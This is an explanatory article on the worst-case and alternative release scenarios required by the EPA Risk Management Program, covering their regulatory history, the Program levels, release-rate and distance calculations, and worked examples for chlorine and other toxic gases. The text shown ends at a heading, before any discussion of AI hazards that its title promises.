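# Worst-case and alternative release scenarios in the EPA Risk Management Program, and their use for frontier AI hazards

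## What the EPA rule requires and why it asks for two scenarios

The Risk Management Program is a set of US federal regulations for facilities that keep large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program under section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, and the regulations are in Part 68 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover about 11,500 facilities, according to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on a revision it proposed in 2026. These include refineries, chemical plants, farm-supply distributors, food manufacturers, warehouses and waterworks. Each facility must do an offsite consequence analysis, which calculates how far beyond the facility an accidental release of its chemicals could do serious harm and who is within that distance. For most processes, the facility must analyze both a worst-case release, using assumptions set by the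 EPA, and a less extreme alternative release that it chooses itself.

For example, a city water plant that disinfects its water with chlorine from one large tank falls under the program if it holds more than the threshold quantity on the EPA's list of regulated substances. The operator first assumes that the tank fails and releases all its chlorine into light wind and stable air, which disperse a gas slowly. The operator then calculates how far from the tank the chlorine would stay above the endpoint, a set concentration that marks the edge of the area of serious injury. (For flammable substances, the endpoint is a blast pressure or a level of heat.) This distance to endpoint is the main output of the analysis. The operator draws a circle with that radius on a map, uses census figures to estimate how many people live inside it, and notes which public receptors it contains. These are offsite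 places where a release could reach members of the public, such as homes, schools and parks.

The operator then analyzes an alternative release, such as a split transfer hose in weather typical of the site, with a shutoff valve that closes as designed. This release must be more likely than the worst case and must reach an endpoint offsite, unless no such release exists. The operator repeats the estimates of distance and population and files both sets of results with the EPA in a risk management plan. The eCFR's *§ 68.12 General requirements* requires each site to file a single plan for all its covered processes (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations). The plan also contains a five-year accident history and data on prevention and emergency response, and the operator must update it at least every five years. EPA documents use the abbreviation RMP for both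 the program and the plan.

### One scenario from Congress, one from the EPA

The program began as a response to the disaster of December 1984, when methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Congress passed a 1986 act on emergency planning and the community's right to know about local chemical stocks, and then added section 112(r) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Paragraph (3) of that section required the EPA to list dangerous substances with a threshold quantity for each, and paragraph (7) required it to issue regulations to prevent, detect and respond to accidental releases. The EPA published the list on January 31, 1994. It proposed the regulations in 1993, supplemented the proposal in 1995, and received more than a thousand comments on the two before publishing the final regulations on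 June 20, 1996, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996). Existing facilities had until June 21, 1999 to comply.

Congress required the worst-case scenario in Section 112(r)(7), which calls for a hazard assessment that evaluates worst-case accidental releases and gives the history of releases over the past five years. It left the EPA to define a worst case. The statute does not mention milder scenarios. The EPA added those, calling them "other more likely scenarios" in its 1993 and 1995 proposals.

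In 1993 the EPA proposed defining the worst case as the instantaneous loss of everything in a process. Hundreds of commenters replied that a complex plant cannot physically lose all its contents at once, and that an estimate based on such an event would help neither the public nor emergency planners. The final rule instead defines the worst-case release scenario as the largest release from the failure of one vessel or one pipe, or a smaller release if it would travel farther offsite because the substance is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the fence. The worst case is therefore more a legal convention than a physical maximum, since two tanks could rupture in the same earthquake and no facility has to model that.

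The agency also let facilities take some protections into account. They may count administrative controls, which are written procedures that limit how much of a substance a vessel or pipe may hold, such as an instruction to keep a tank half full. A few commenters objected that procedures fail, but the EPA sided with the majority, who argued that such controls are reliable at many sites and that counting them would encourage other sites to adopt them. A plant that exceeds its own limit without redoing the analysis violates the rule. Facilities may also count passive mitigation, which is equipment, such as a dike or a building, that limits a release without human, mechanical or other energy input. The equipment must be able to survive the event that broke the vessel. Facilities may not count active mitigation, such as a scrubber or a shutoff valve, which does need such input. Some commenters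 wanted credit for active systems with backups, but the EPA refused, noting that explosions have destroyed fire-water pipes in past accidents.

For the alternative release, the EPA wanted facilities to be free to choose the events most useful for emergency planning and for communicating with the public and first responders. It also let them count active mitigation, which its 1993 draft had ruled out. The agency had come to think it unrealistic to assume that all the equipment a company has installed to guard against a catastrophe would fail. The final rule adopted the name "alternative" because the EPA thought the earlier wording, "more likely," suggested that a catastrophic release was certain to occur, when such releases are rare. The new name is perhaps also more accurate, since facilities don't have to estimate the probability of the release they choose.

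The EPA deliberately left probabilities out. Many commenters had asked it to sort facilities by site-specific risk, and some wanted that to include the likelihood of a release. The EPA answered that likelihood depends on the equipment, its upkeep, the operators and the safety systems, and that data on these rarely exist. Using manufacturers' failure rates instead would introduce an error of unknown size. Delaware had tried a simple risk-based scheme on fewer than 100 facilities. Smaller companies struggled with it and relied on state officials to determine their status, and the state advised against a national version. The EPA then expected its rule to cover 66,000 facilities, several times the present number. These objections rest on burden and missing data, so they are weaker for any industry that keeps good failure records.

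The two scenarios end up differing in almost every input:

| | Worst-case release scenario | Alternative release scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the event | The rule: the single vessel or pipe failure that reaches farthest | The facility, within broad limits |
| Weather | Light wind and very stable air, unless three years of site records rule that out | Typical for the site |
| Mitigation credited | Passive mitigation and administrative controls | Passive and active mitigation |
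| Purpose | Showing the community the hazard; deciding which processes qualify for the lightest duties | Talking with the public and first responders; emergency planning |

### Coverage and the three Program levels

The rule sets duties for each process rather than for a whole site. A process is any activity that uses, stores, makes or handles a regulated substance, and connected vessels count as one process. A process that contains more than the threshold quantity of a regulated substance falls into one of three tiers of duties, called Program levels 1, 2 and 3. One site can have processes at different levels.

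Program 1 is the least demanding, and the eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability* sets three conditions for it. No release from the process may have caused an offsite death, injury or environmental clean-up in the past five years. The operator must have coordinated emergency procedures with local responders. The worst-case distance to endpoint must be shorter than the distance to the nearest public receptor. A process that fails any of these conditions goes into Program 3 if it belongs to one of ten listed industry codes, which include pulp mills, petroleum refineries and several branches of chemical manufacturing, or if it is subject to the Process Safety Management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Otherwise, it goes into Program 2.

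The water plant's program level depends partly on its owner and location. Homes usually surround a city plant, which makes it ineligible for Program 1. OSHA has no authority over public employers, so a publicly owned plant falls under Program 2 if the state doesn't run its own OSHA program. The same tank at a privately owned plant is a Program 3 process if it holds enough chlorine for the OSHA standard to apply.

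The duties grow with the program level. The operator of a Program 1 process must analyse the worst case, report the accident history, coordinate with responders and sign a statement that "no additional measures are necessary to prevent offsite impacts from accidental releases". Programs 2 and 3 add an analysis of the alternative release, a management system, a prevention program and an emergency response program. The Program 3 prevention requirements match the OSHA standard almost word for word. Program 2 has a shorter version for simpler operations, which mostly store and handle chemicals rather than react them.

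The worst-case result therefore has a direct legal effect, and commenters complained that with such an extreme scenario hardly anyone would qualify for Program 1. The EPA replied that the severity was intentional. Program 1 requires no extra prevention, and the agency could justify that for every qualifying process only if even a very pessimistic release would not reach the public, because a lesser one then almost certainly wouldn't either. The rule also gives companies a reason to store less, since a smaller quantity shortens the worst-case distance. The EPA declined to use the alternative release to set Program levels. Doing so would have required strict criteria for the scenario, and facilities would have lost the freedom to choose one that is useful to the fire department. The agency was also wary of basing legal duties on active equipment that may fail. The size of the nearby population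 does not move a process between Programs 2 and 3, so a tank beside one farmhouse can carry the same duties as a tank beside ten thousand flats.

### How many scenarios a site owes

A facility usually has to analyse more scenarios than it files. According to the EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented*, an operator may need to analyse the worst case for every covered process, and for each regulated substance within it, to find out which release reaches farthest.

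The plan's contents depend on the Program level. For each Program 1 process, the site reports one worst-case scenario and no alternative release. If the process contains several substances above their thresholds, the operator reports the one with the greatest distance to endpoint. The 1996 preamble is unclear on this point because it describes one worst case for all toxics and one for all flammables without distinguishing the levels. The EPA later had to confirm that each Program 1 process needs its own worst-case scenario.

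A site may pool its processes in Programs 2 and 3. It files one worst-case scenario to represent all its toxic substances and one to represent all its flammable ones. It also files one alternative scenario for each toxic substance and a single one for all flammables. Flammable substances do much the same kind of damage, so a separate scenario for each would add little. Toxic substances vary more, and a few commenters thought that no single one could represent the rest even in the worst case, but the EPA kept the single toxic worst case.

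The water plant, with chlorine alone, must analyze one worst-case scenario and one alternative scenario. If it also stores ammonia above the threshold, it must analyze three scenarios, one toxic worst case and two alternatives. A Program 3 chemical plant with three toxic and five flammable substances would have to analyze two worst cases and four alternatives.

The operator must report an additional worst-case scenario when a release from another Program 2 or 3 process could affect public receptors that the reported one would miss. For example, a long industrial site might have a large tank at its northern end and a smaller one at its southern end. A release from the large tank would reach farther, but its circle may stop short of a school just beyond the southern fence. If the smaller tank's circle covers the school, the operator has to report that scenario as well.

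### The 2024 rule and the 2026 proposal

The EPA has revised the program several times, mostly its prevention requirements. Amendments in 2017 added requirements for prevention, emergency response and disclosure, but most never took effect, and a 2019 rule withdrew or weakened some of them. The 2024 Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention rule restored many. Facilities have until May 10, 2027 to meet most of its requirements, which include outside audits, root-cause analysis after accidents, backup power for monitoring equipment and, for some processes, a study of safer technologies and alternatives. The EPA had declined to require such a study in 1996, saying it would bring no significant additional benefit.

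On March 12, 2025, the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and on February 24, 2026, it published a proposed replacement, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal would change the 2024 rule on fourteen subjects. It would require studies of safer technologies only for newly built processes, not existing ones. It would either drop the requirement for outside audits or limit it to facilities with two accidents in five years. It also covers employee participation, emergency exercises, natural hazards, the definition of a retail facility and public access to information. The EPA estimates that the changes would save more than $230 million a year.

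The fourteen subjects do not include the release scenarios or their assumptions. The proposal has a separate heading for numbering corrections, and the current text contains at least one outdated reference. The section on general requirements cites § 68.10(g) for Program 1 eligibility, but that paragraph now lists the May 2027 deadlines, and the eligibility conditions have moved to paragraph (j).

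The comment period closed in May 2026 with about 31,000 comments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Writing on August 7, the firm expected a final rule late in the year and advised facilities to keep complying with the existing requirements until then.

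## Calculating the worst-case release

To estimate how far a release would travel, an operator must first work out how much of the substance escapes and how fast. Under section 68.25 of the eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), the operator finds the largest quantity in any one vessel or pipe, taking account of administrative controls, and checks whether a release of a smaller quantity elsewhere on the site would travel farther. It then calculates the release rate, usually in pounds per minute.

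Under the EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009), the operator assumes that a ground-level release happens and does not have to consider its possible causes or probability. A new tank and a badly corroded one therefore have the same worst case if they hold the same amount. The operator may use another recognized model instead, but the guidance's equations are simple enough to work by hand.

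### The largest quantity in one vessel or pipe

The rule's definition of a vessel includes tanks, reactors, drums, cylinders, pipes and hoses, and the operator uses the greatest amount held in any one of them. The vessel holding the most is sometimes a railcar or tank truck, because a transport container counts as part of the facility while a hose connects it to the plant for loading or unloading. The EPA (1996) noted that this can happen at sites that have reduced their own storage. For a liquid in a pipe, the operator counts the liquid in the full length of pipe that carries it on the site, since it can run out of both sides of a break.

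Operators count connected tanks as one process when determining whether the program applies, but not when calculating the worst case. When asked about two vessels joined by a closed valve, the EPA said that the operator should include only the greatest amount in a single vessel. The agency had asked in 1995 whether to add whatever might drain from equipment connected to the broken vessel, and many commenters opposed the idea. The EPA agreed that this flow would be hard to calculate, and thought it would probably prolong the release rather than speed it up.

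The final rule sets the quantity at the maximum that the vessel can hold under the site's administrative controls, meaning its written limits. The EPA had also considered using the vessel's full design capacity, but that would have given no credit to a company that keeps a tank half empty for safety. Another option was the site's past or expected inventory, but a site that has stored little in the past can still fill the tank tomorrow. A mechanical device that prevents overfilling does not lower the quantity by itself, because the agency wanted a written procedure as a backup in case the device failed.

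Written procedures can also raise the worst-case quantity. Many plants keep a tank half full so that it can take material from other equipment in an emergency. According to the EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*, the operator must include any amount that might be added this way. Suppose a tank has a written limit of 20,000 pounds, but the plant's shutdown procedure would pump another 15,000 pounds into it. The worst-case quantity is then 35,000 pounds.

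The operator then looks for a smaller quantity that would reach farther offsite, such as the contents of a hot, pressurized reactor or of a small tank beside the fence. The EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* confirms that the worst case is whichever release goes farthest beyond the site boundary. Location matters most for flammable substances, because they generally have shorter distances to the endpoint than toxic ones. The operator of a site with many vessels may therefore have to run the calculation several times. Some vessels can be ruled out in advance, since a highly toxic gas will usually reach much farther than the same weight of a mildly toxic liquid that evaporates slowly.

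### Toxic gases

In the worst-case scenario, a toxic gas escapes over 10 minutes, so the release rate is the quantity divided by 10. In the EPA's example, a tank holds 2,500 pounds of diborane gas, so the rate is 250 pounds per minute.

If the tank is inside a building, the operator may multiply the rate by 0.55, which gives 138 pounds per minute to the outside air. The factor is meant for a fully enclosed but not airtight space directly next to the outdoors. An interior room would justify a smaller factor, and a building whose doors or windows might be open would need a larger one.

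The 10-minute rule also covers gases that a site keeps liquid under pressure, such as the chlorine at some water plants. The EPA explained in 1999 that these liquids are often far above their boiling point. When the vessel breaks and the pressure drops, they vaporize fast enough for the whole quantity to escape within 10 minutes. A dike around a pressurized tank therefore doesn't lower the calculated rate, but enclosing the tank in a building can.

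### Toxic liquids

A substance that is liquid at ordinary temperatures spills all at once and spreads into a pool one centimeter deep. It enters the air only as fast as the pool evaporates. For a spill with no dike or building around it, the guidance uses this equation:

release rate = quantity × 1.4 × LFA × DF

The density factor (DF) converts pounds of liquid into square feet of pool at a depth of one centimeter. The liquid factor ambient (LFA) reflects how readily the substance evaporates at 25 °C, and 1.4 adjusts for the light wind the rule prescribes. The operator looks up each substance's DF and LFA in a table. If a dike confines the pool to a smaller area, the operator uses that area in place of the quantity and density factor.

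The EPA gives worked examples for a tank holding 20,000 pounds of bromine, first inside a dike and then inside a shed. The open-ground figure below comes from applying the equation for an undiked spill to the same tank.

| Where the bromine spills | Pool area (square feet) | Calculation | Release rate (pounds per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, smooth ground | 3,200 | 20,000 × 1.4 × 0.073 × 0.16 | about 327 |
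| Dike 10 feet square, with 4-foot walls | 100 | 1.4 × 0.073 × 100 | 10 |
| Closed shed 10 feet square, no dike | 100 | 0.1 × 10 | 1 |

The dike cuts the release rate by a factor of 32, the ratio of the two pool areas. The shed cuts it by another factor of ten, because the guidance assumes that only a tenth of the vapor escapes a closed building. Slower evaporation in the dike makes the vapor cloud less concentrated, which shortens the distance to the endpoint. If nobody cleans up the spill, the same amount of bromine eventually evaporates with or without the dike, but it takes about 33 hours with the dike and about an hour without it.

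The dike also has to be large enough to hold the spill. In this example, the bromine fills it to a depth of just over a foot. If the walls were only six inches high, the dike would hold 50 of the 106 cubic feet of bromine, and the rest would run over and spread to a depth of one centimeter. Under the guidance's method for overflows, the total pool would cover nearly 1,800 square feet and give off about 182 pounds per minute, more than half the rate with no dike.

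These bromine figures are for 25 °C. The rule requires the operator to use the highest daily maximum temperature of the past three years, or the process temperature if that is higher. At 35 °C, the rate from the full-height dike rises from 10 to 15 pounds per minute. Heat has a much greater effect on a liquid near its boiling point. An undiked spill of 20,000 pounds of acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics and fibers, gives off 307 pounds per minute at ambient temperature and 1,880 when hot. The hot pool evaporates in 11 minutes, so it behaves almost like a gas.

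Water solutions of toxic substances need different treatment, because the toxic part evaporates fastest at the start and slows as the solution weakens. The operator only has to consider the first 10 minutes. In one example in the guidance, 50,000 pounds of 37 percent hydrochloric acid spills into a 9,000-square-foot dike and gives off hydrogen chloride at 107 pounds per minute. If the same acid is in a hot process and the operator has no data on its vapor pressure, the guidance's fallback is to assume that all 18,500 pounds of hydrogen chloride in the solution escape as a gas, at a rate of 1,850 pounds per minute.

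### Refrigerated gases

Some sites store toxic gas as a liquid by chilling it instead of pressurizing it. If the liquid spills, it must absorb heat to boil away, so it may enter the air more slowly than a pressurized gas would. The EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration* lets the operator treat the release as a liquid spill only if passive mitigation holds it in a pool more than one centimeter deep. Otherwise the operator must treat it as a gas that escapes in 10 minutes. Modeling had shown that a pool of one centimeter or less would evaporate within that time anyway.

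A dike can greatly reduce the calculated release rate. In an EPA example, a tank of 50,000 pounds of refrigerated chlorine stands inside a dike of 275 square feet, and the chlorine boils off at 73 pounds per minute. Without the dike, the chlorine would count as a gas and the rate would be 5,000 pounds per minute, almost 70 times as high.

### Flammable substances and the 1999 amendment

For flammable substances, the worst case is a vapor cloud explosion, so the operator needs to know how much vapor is in the cloud. The 1996 rule required operators to assume that everything in the vessel, whether gas or liquid, vaporized and exploded. The EPA had not allowed for spilled liquid that stays in a contained pool, because it believed that companies avoided putting dikes or similar containment under flammable storage for fire safety reasons.

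The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, challenged this part of the rule in court. It argued that many sites do contain flammable spills, with layouts that keep a burning pool away from storage tanks, and that containment limits the vapor available for an explosion. The EPA accepted that it had treated flammable liquids more strictly than toxic ones, and settled. It published the amendment on May 26, 1999, less than four weeks before the first risk management plans were due.

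Since then, the worst-case calculation for a flammable liquid has counted only the vapor that forms in the first 10 minutes. The same is true for refrigerated flammable gases in a contained pool more than one centimeter deep. For example, if a flammable liquid evaporates from its pool at 300 pounds per minute, the operator calculates the explosion using 3,000 pounds of vapor, even if the tank held 100,000 pounds of liquid. Other flammable gases, including those liquefied under pressure, still count in full. The amendment did not change which facilities the program covers, but it could shorten the worst-case distance for a flammable liquid considerably, which may be enough to qualify the process for Program 1.

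### Which passive mitigation earns credit

Passive mitigation includes dikes, buildings, containment walls, catch basins, drains and trenches. The EPA also treats a sufficiently buried tank as protected, but the operator should then consider a failure of its connected pipes.

In 1995 the EPA proposed that protection such as a dike must survive the event that broke the vessel and still work afterward. It gave earthquakes, storms and explosions as examples of such events. If the event that breaks a tank also cracks its dike, the liquid will spread as though the dike weren't there. Under the guidance, an operator likewise can't take credit for a building that they have reason to believe would not withstand the force of the release.

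This condition is hard to reconcile with the instruction to ignore causes. An operator can't judge whether a dike would survive the event without assuming a particular event, and the answer may differ between a split weld and an earthquake. The rule does not say which event to assume, so a site could perhaps choose a mild one and keep its credit for the dike. Section 68.39 of the eCFR provides a partial check by requiring the operator to record any passive mitigation it assumed and the expected effect on the release quantity and rate. For the bromine tank, an inspector could see from that record that the reported rate depends on a 32-fold reduction from the dike, and could ask how strong the dike is.

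### How the EPA arrived at 10 minutes and one centimeter

The EPA's first proposal, published on October 20, 1993, defined the worst-case release as the instantaneous loss of everything in a process, with every protection failing. Many commenters objected that such a loss was impossible. They also pointed out that the proposal departed from the EPA's own *Technical Guidance for Hazards Analysis*, a 1987 manual that communities were already using to plan for chemical emergencies. Most of them wanted a method like the manual's.

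In 1995, the EPA proposed applying the 10-minute release from an existing manual to the largest vessel or pipe instead of the whole process. It also proposed letting sites count passive mitigation when they calculated the release. Some commenters objected that a worst case should allow for passive systems failing too. Most commenters thought it unrealistic to assume that equipment built for a catastrophe would fail in one, and the EPA also wanted to encourage sites to install more passive systems.

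For liquids, the 1995 version assumed that the pool formed over 10 minutes, but the final rule of 1996 returned to an instantaneous spill, which was closer to the 1993 proposal. The reason was mainly practical. If the liquid ran out gradually, the operator would have to calculate evaporation from both the escaping liquid and the growing pool, which takes a complex computer model and a lot of data. The EPA also thought that liquid would pour out of a broken vessel so quickly that most of the release would come from evaporation of the full pool. The rule's fixed pool depth of one centimeter simplifies the calculation further, because the operator can find the pool's area from the quantity alone. An operator whose tank stands on rough or unpaved ground may use the actual surface instead. According to the guidance, its method may greatly overestimate a spill onto porous soil.

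### Does a 10-minute release make sense for every tank?

Before the 10-minute rule was final, Marx and Cornwell (1996), of the firm Quest Consultants, objected in *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* that it ignores the size of the hole and the pressure behind it, which determine how fast a real tank empties. They compared three tanks of pressurized ammonia of different sizes, each with a three-inch outlet pipe. If the pipe breaks, each tank loses 205 pounds of ammonia per second, so a larger tank takes longer to empty.

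The middle tank is sized to empty in exactly 10 minutes, so the EPA's method gives the right rate for it. The small tank holds half as much and would empty in about five minutes, so the method gives only half the real rate and a hazard zone that is too short. The large tank holds twice as much and would take about 20 minutes to empty, so the method gives twice the real rate and exaggerates the hazard.

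The result for the large tank undermines the EPA's worst case less than it seems to. Marx and Cornwell treat a break in the largest pipe connection as the credible worst case, whereas the EPA meant failure of the vessel itself. If the tank wall splits open, a three-inch pipe no longer limits the flow, and a large tank might well empty in 10 minutes. The small tank is a stronger objection, because a broken pipe alone is enough to exceed the official worst case, and a split wall would presumably be worse still.

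Commenters had similarly complained that the method did not account for all the conditions of a particular process. The EPA replied that the 10-minute release was reasonable and representative of past accidents, and that operators could use dispersion models that better reflect their sites. The second part of this reply doesn't address the complaint, because a dispersion model calculates how gas spreads after it has escaped. The operator must still assume that one-tenth of the quantity escapes each minute, unless passive mitigation reduces the rate.

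A better defense of the fixed release duration is that it keeps the analysis simple and its results comparable between sites, as the EPA wanted. The guidance describes its distances as rough estimates. Because the duration is fixed, a company can shorten its worst-case distance by storing less but not by fitting a narrower outlet pipe, even where the narrower pipe would slow a real release.

### Many small containers in one place

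The single-vessel rule has a different weakness in places such as chemical warehouses, where a pallet or rack may hold many containers of a few pounds each. The EPA raised this problem in July 2014, when it asked for public comment on modernizing the program. *EPA RFI*, a summary by the process-safety consultancy Primatech, reports that the agency listed numerous incidents involving containers stored this way. The EPA still believed that the existing rule gave reasonable estimates in most cases, but it asked whether operators should add up all the containers in a process, or at least those in one storage area.

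The worst case under the rule can be much smaller than a release from all the containers at a site. Suppose a warehouse keeps 500 cylinders side by side, each with 100 pounds of a toxic gas. The worst case under the rule is the loss of one cylinder, at 10 pounds per minute. If a fire burst all of them within 10 minutes, the rate would be 5,000 pounds per minute. The rule already counts separate vessels as a single process if they are close enough together to be involved in the same release. The warehouse therefore falls under the program because of its combined stock, but its reported worst case is based on one five-hundredth of that stock. If no public receptor lies within the short distance calculated for that release, the process may even qualify for Program 1.

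This problem seems more serious than the one Marx and Cornwell found, because it always understates the hazard. The EPA's 1996 argument about connected equipment doesn't resolve it, because material draining from a connected pipe may only prolong a release, while each cylinder that bursts in a fire adds to the release rate.

One argument against adding all the containers together is that a fire might take hours to spread through a warehouse, so treating the whole stock as one release would bring back the 1993 assumption that commenters had rejected as impossible. It would also be hard to decide which containers to count together. The EPA asked how small a container should be to count, how close together containers should stand, whether to give credit for barriers between them, and what the change would cost small businesses. It also asked whether a worst case should include a neighboring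 plant connected by a pipeline. None of this led to a change in the release scenario, and the amendment history in the eCFR shows no revision of section 68.25 after May 1999.

### Common errors

The rule and the guidance leave room for several mistakes:

- An operator may use 25 °C for everything. The guidance allows this as the temperature of the outside air, even at a site with hotter summers, but the spilled liquid must still be at its highest temperature.
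- The guidance's chapter on choosing a worst case dates from April 1999, a month before the amendment on flammables, and still puts the whole contents of the vessel into the explosion. The EPA said that operators could go on using the full quantity, but a site that does so may overstate its distance and miss out on Program 1.
- Some substances are both toxic and flammable. The operator analyzes only the hazard for which the EPA listed the substance.
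- A building earns no credit for a chemical that workers handle outdoors, for instance when they move it from one building to another.
- The EPA's online answer about smaller quantities that reach farther cites paragraph (h) of section 68.25. The 1999 amendment moved that provision to paragraph (i), and paragraph (h) now deals with passive mitigation.

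## Calculating how far the release reaches and how many people live there

Once the operator knows how fast the chemical enters the air, they estimate how far it travels before its concentration falls to the endpoint. They can look up the release rate in the EPA guidance's tables and read off a distance in miles, or they can run a dispersion model. Either way, section 68.22 of the rule fixes the weather and most other conditions, so a company can't shorten its worst-case distance by assuming weather that disperses the chemical faster.

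### The fixed conditions

| Condition | Worst-case assumption | Effect on the distance | When the operator may use something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 1.5 meters per second (3.4 miles per hour) | Longer, because light wind dilutes a gas slowly | Three years of records show that the wind was always stronger |
| Stability of the air | Class F, very stable | Longer, because stable air mixes little | Three years of records show that the air was always less stable |
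| Air temperature and humidity | Highest daily maximum of the past three years; average humidity | Heat makes it longer for liquids; otherwise a small effect | Users of the EPA's tables may assume 25 °C and 50 percent humidity |
| Height of a toxic release | Ground level | Usually longer | Never |
| Terrain | Urban or rural, whichever fits the site | Urban terrain makes it shorter | The site's surroundings decide |
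| Gas density | Heavier than air or about the same, whichever fits | A heavy gas often goes farther, especially in urban terrain | The substance and its storage decide |

Meteorologists grade the stability of the air from A (very unstable) to F (stable). Class F is typical of clear, calm nights, when the ground cools the air above it and the cold layer hardly mixes with the air higher up. *Offsite Consequences of Accidental Releases*, a summary from South Carolina's environmental agency (SCDHEC), describes Class F as night-time weather.

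The operator of a windy site can ask to assume more favorable weather, but one still night in the three years of records rules that out. The records can come from a nearby airport or the National Weather Service. The EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis*, a chapter of its general guidance on the program, warns that a small difference in wind speed probably won't shorten the calculated distance much. An operator with favorable records also needs a model to use them, because the worst-case lookup tables all assume a wind speed of 1.5 meters per second and class F atmospheric stability.

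The prescribed weather combines conditions from different times of day. The highest temperature in three years almost certainly occurred on a summer afternoon, while class F stability occurs at night. The EPA acknowledges that the required conditions rarely occur together and are unlikely to last long. It also warns that a real release could be worse than the calculated one, for example if the process runs at very high temperature or pressure, or if a temperature inversion traps the gas under a layer of warm air.

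The ground-level assumption applies even where a ground-level release is unlikely, such as at a plant whose relief valves vent from a tall stack. Gas from a stack would normally dilute before reaching the ground, so the assumption tends to overstate how far the release reaches.

The choice between urban and rural terrain matters more than any of these details. Obstacles stir up the air and dilute the cloud faster. Urban means there are many obstacles in the immediate area, and trees count, so a plant in a forest may be classed as urban. Rural means flat, open ground without buildings nearby. The definition covers only the immediate area, but a cloud that starts among buildings on the edge of a town may soon cross open fields, and the calculation still applies urban dilution along its whole path.

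Gas density has a less predictable effect. Dense gases stay near the ground until they have mixed with enough air, and the guidance has separate tables for them. The operator can't always tell from the substance alone which table to use. Ammonia is lighter than air, but when it escapes from a pressurized tank, it carries liquid droplets and behaves like a dense gas. At 1,000 pounds per minute in urban terrain, pressurized ammonia reaches 1.2 miles, while ammonia that behaves as a light gas reaches 0.6 miles. In open country, the distances are closer, at 1.8 and 1.6 miles respectively.

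### Where the toxic endpoints come from

Appendix A of the rule lists an endpoint for each toxic substance in milligrams per liter of air. According to the EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), a chapter written for warehouses, many of these endpoints are the second-level values in the Emergency Response Planning Guidelines of the American Industrial Hygiene Association, a professional body for workplace health. At or below that concentration, nearly everyone should be able to breathe the air for up to an hour without irreversible or other serious harm, or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves.

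By this definition, most people at the edge of the circle could still escape. The endpoint is well below a lethal concentration, which is one reason the distance is so long. The EPA describes the endpoint as protective of the general public.

Operators apply the same endpoint however long the exposure lasts, although the guideline assumes one hour. A cloud released over 10 minutes might pass a house in much less than an hour, in which case the endpoint overstates the harm. Bromine evaporating from a dike for 33 hours could expose neighbors for far longer than an hour if the wind held its direction, and the endpoint would then understate the harm.

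The EPA does not seem to have revised the best-known values since the program began. Its 1999 guidance for chemical distributors gives 0.0087 milligrams per liter for chlorine, 0.14 for ammonia and 0.0078 for sulfur dioxide. Hall and Johnson (2020) taught the same three values in *Offsite Consequence Analysis Requirements & Modeling*, a training course for California inspectors. Becker (2025), in *Offsite Consequence Analysis*, used the same value for ammonia and converted it to 200 parts per million. The same conversion gives about 3 parts per million for chlorine.

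### One ton of chlorine

Suppose a water plant keeps its chlorine in one-ton containers. The worst case is the loss of one container, which releases 2,000 pounds in 10 minutes, or 200 pounds per minute. The EPA's chlorine table gives a distance of 3.0 miles for a rural site and 1.3 miles for an urban one.

The EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), the chapter for distributors, also offers an equation that reproduces the tables closely:

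distance in miles = A × (release rate)^B

For chlorine, A is 0.227 and B is 0.4879 at a rural site, and A is 0.0878 and B is 0.5134 at an urban site. With a release rate of 200, the equation again gives 3.0 miles for the rural site and 1.3 miles for the urban site.

Both exponents are close to one-half, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the release rate. Doubling the distance takes about four times as much chlorine. The area of the circle grows with the square of the distance, so it grows almost in proportion to the amount of chlorine in the vessel. If people are spread evenly around the plant, halving that amount roughly halves the number of people inside the circle.

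Passive mitigation works through the same equation. A closed building cuts the release rate to 110 pounds per minute, which reduces the rural distance from 3.0 to 2.2 miles. The area of the circle falls by almost half, from 28 square miles to about 15.

The square-root relationship also affects how often operators revisit their results. The EPA tells them to revise the analysis when a change at the site at least doubles or halves the distance. If the rural plant replaced its one-ton containers with vessels three times as large, the distance would rise to 5.2 miles. This is less than double, so the plant might not have to revise its analysis before the next regular update, even though the circle would cover three times the area.

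The chlorine table also gives distances for the warehouse with 500 100-pound cylinders, if they hold chlorine. The official worst case, in which one cylinder releases its gas, reaches 0.7 miles in open country. If a fire burst all 500 within 10 minutes, the gas would reach 14 miles.

### The same ton of other gases

The distributor chapter has constants for six gases. Putting one ton of each through its equation gives these results:

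| Gas (2,000 pounds over 10 minutes) | Endpoint (milligrams per liter) | Rural distance (miles) | Urban distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.00081 | 19 | 16 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 0.0078 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Chlorine | 0.0087 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Ethylene oxide | 0.09 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Ammonia | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Methyl chloride | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A lower endpoint means a longer distance, but similar reductions in the endpoint can increase the distance by different amounts. Chlorine has an endpoint about a tenth of ethylene oxide's and travels less than twice as far in open country, while phosgene, with an endpoint about a tenth of chlorine's, travels six times as far as chlorine.

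Much of this unevenness probably comes from differences between the tables rather than between the gases. The EPA's guidance has special tables for ammonia, chlorine and sulfur dioxide, based on more realistic assumptions. Operators use generic tables for nearly all other substances. For the ton of chlorine, the generic table for dense gases, with its rounding rules, would give 7.4 miles in open country and 5.4 miles in urban terrain, compared with 3.0 and 1.3 in the chlorine table.

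The EPA says that even very uncertain distance estimates can help local planners compare facilities and decide which to deal with first. That works for two chlorine sites, but when planners compare a chlorine site with a phosgene site, part of the difference in distance comes from the use of two different calculation methods.

### Spilled liquids

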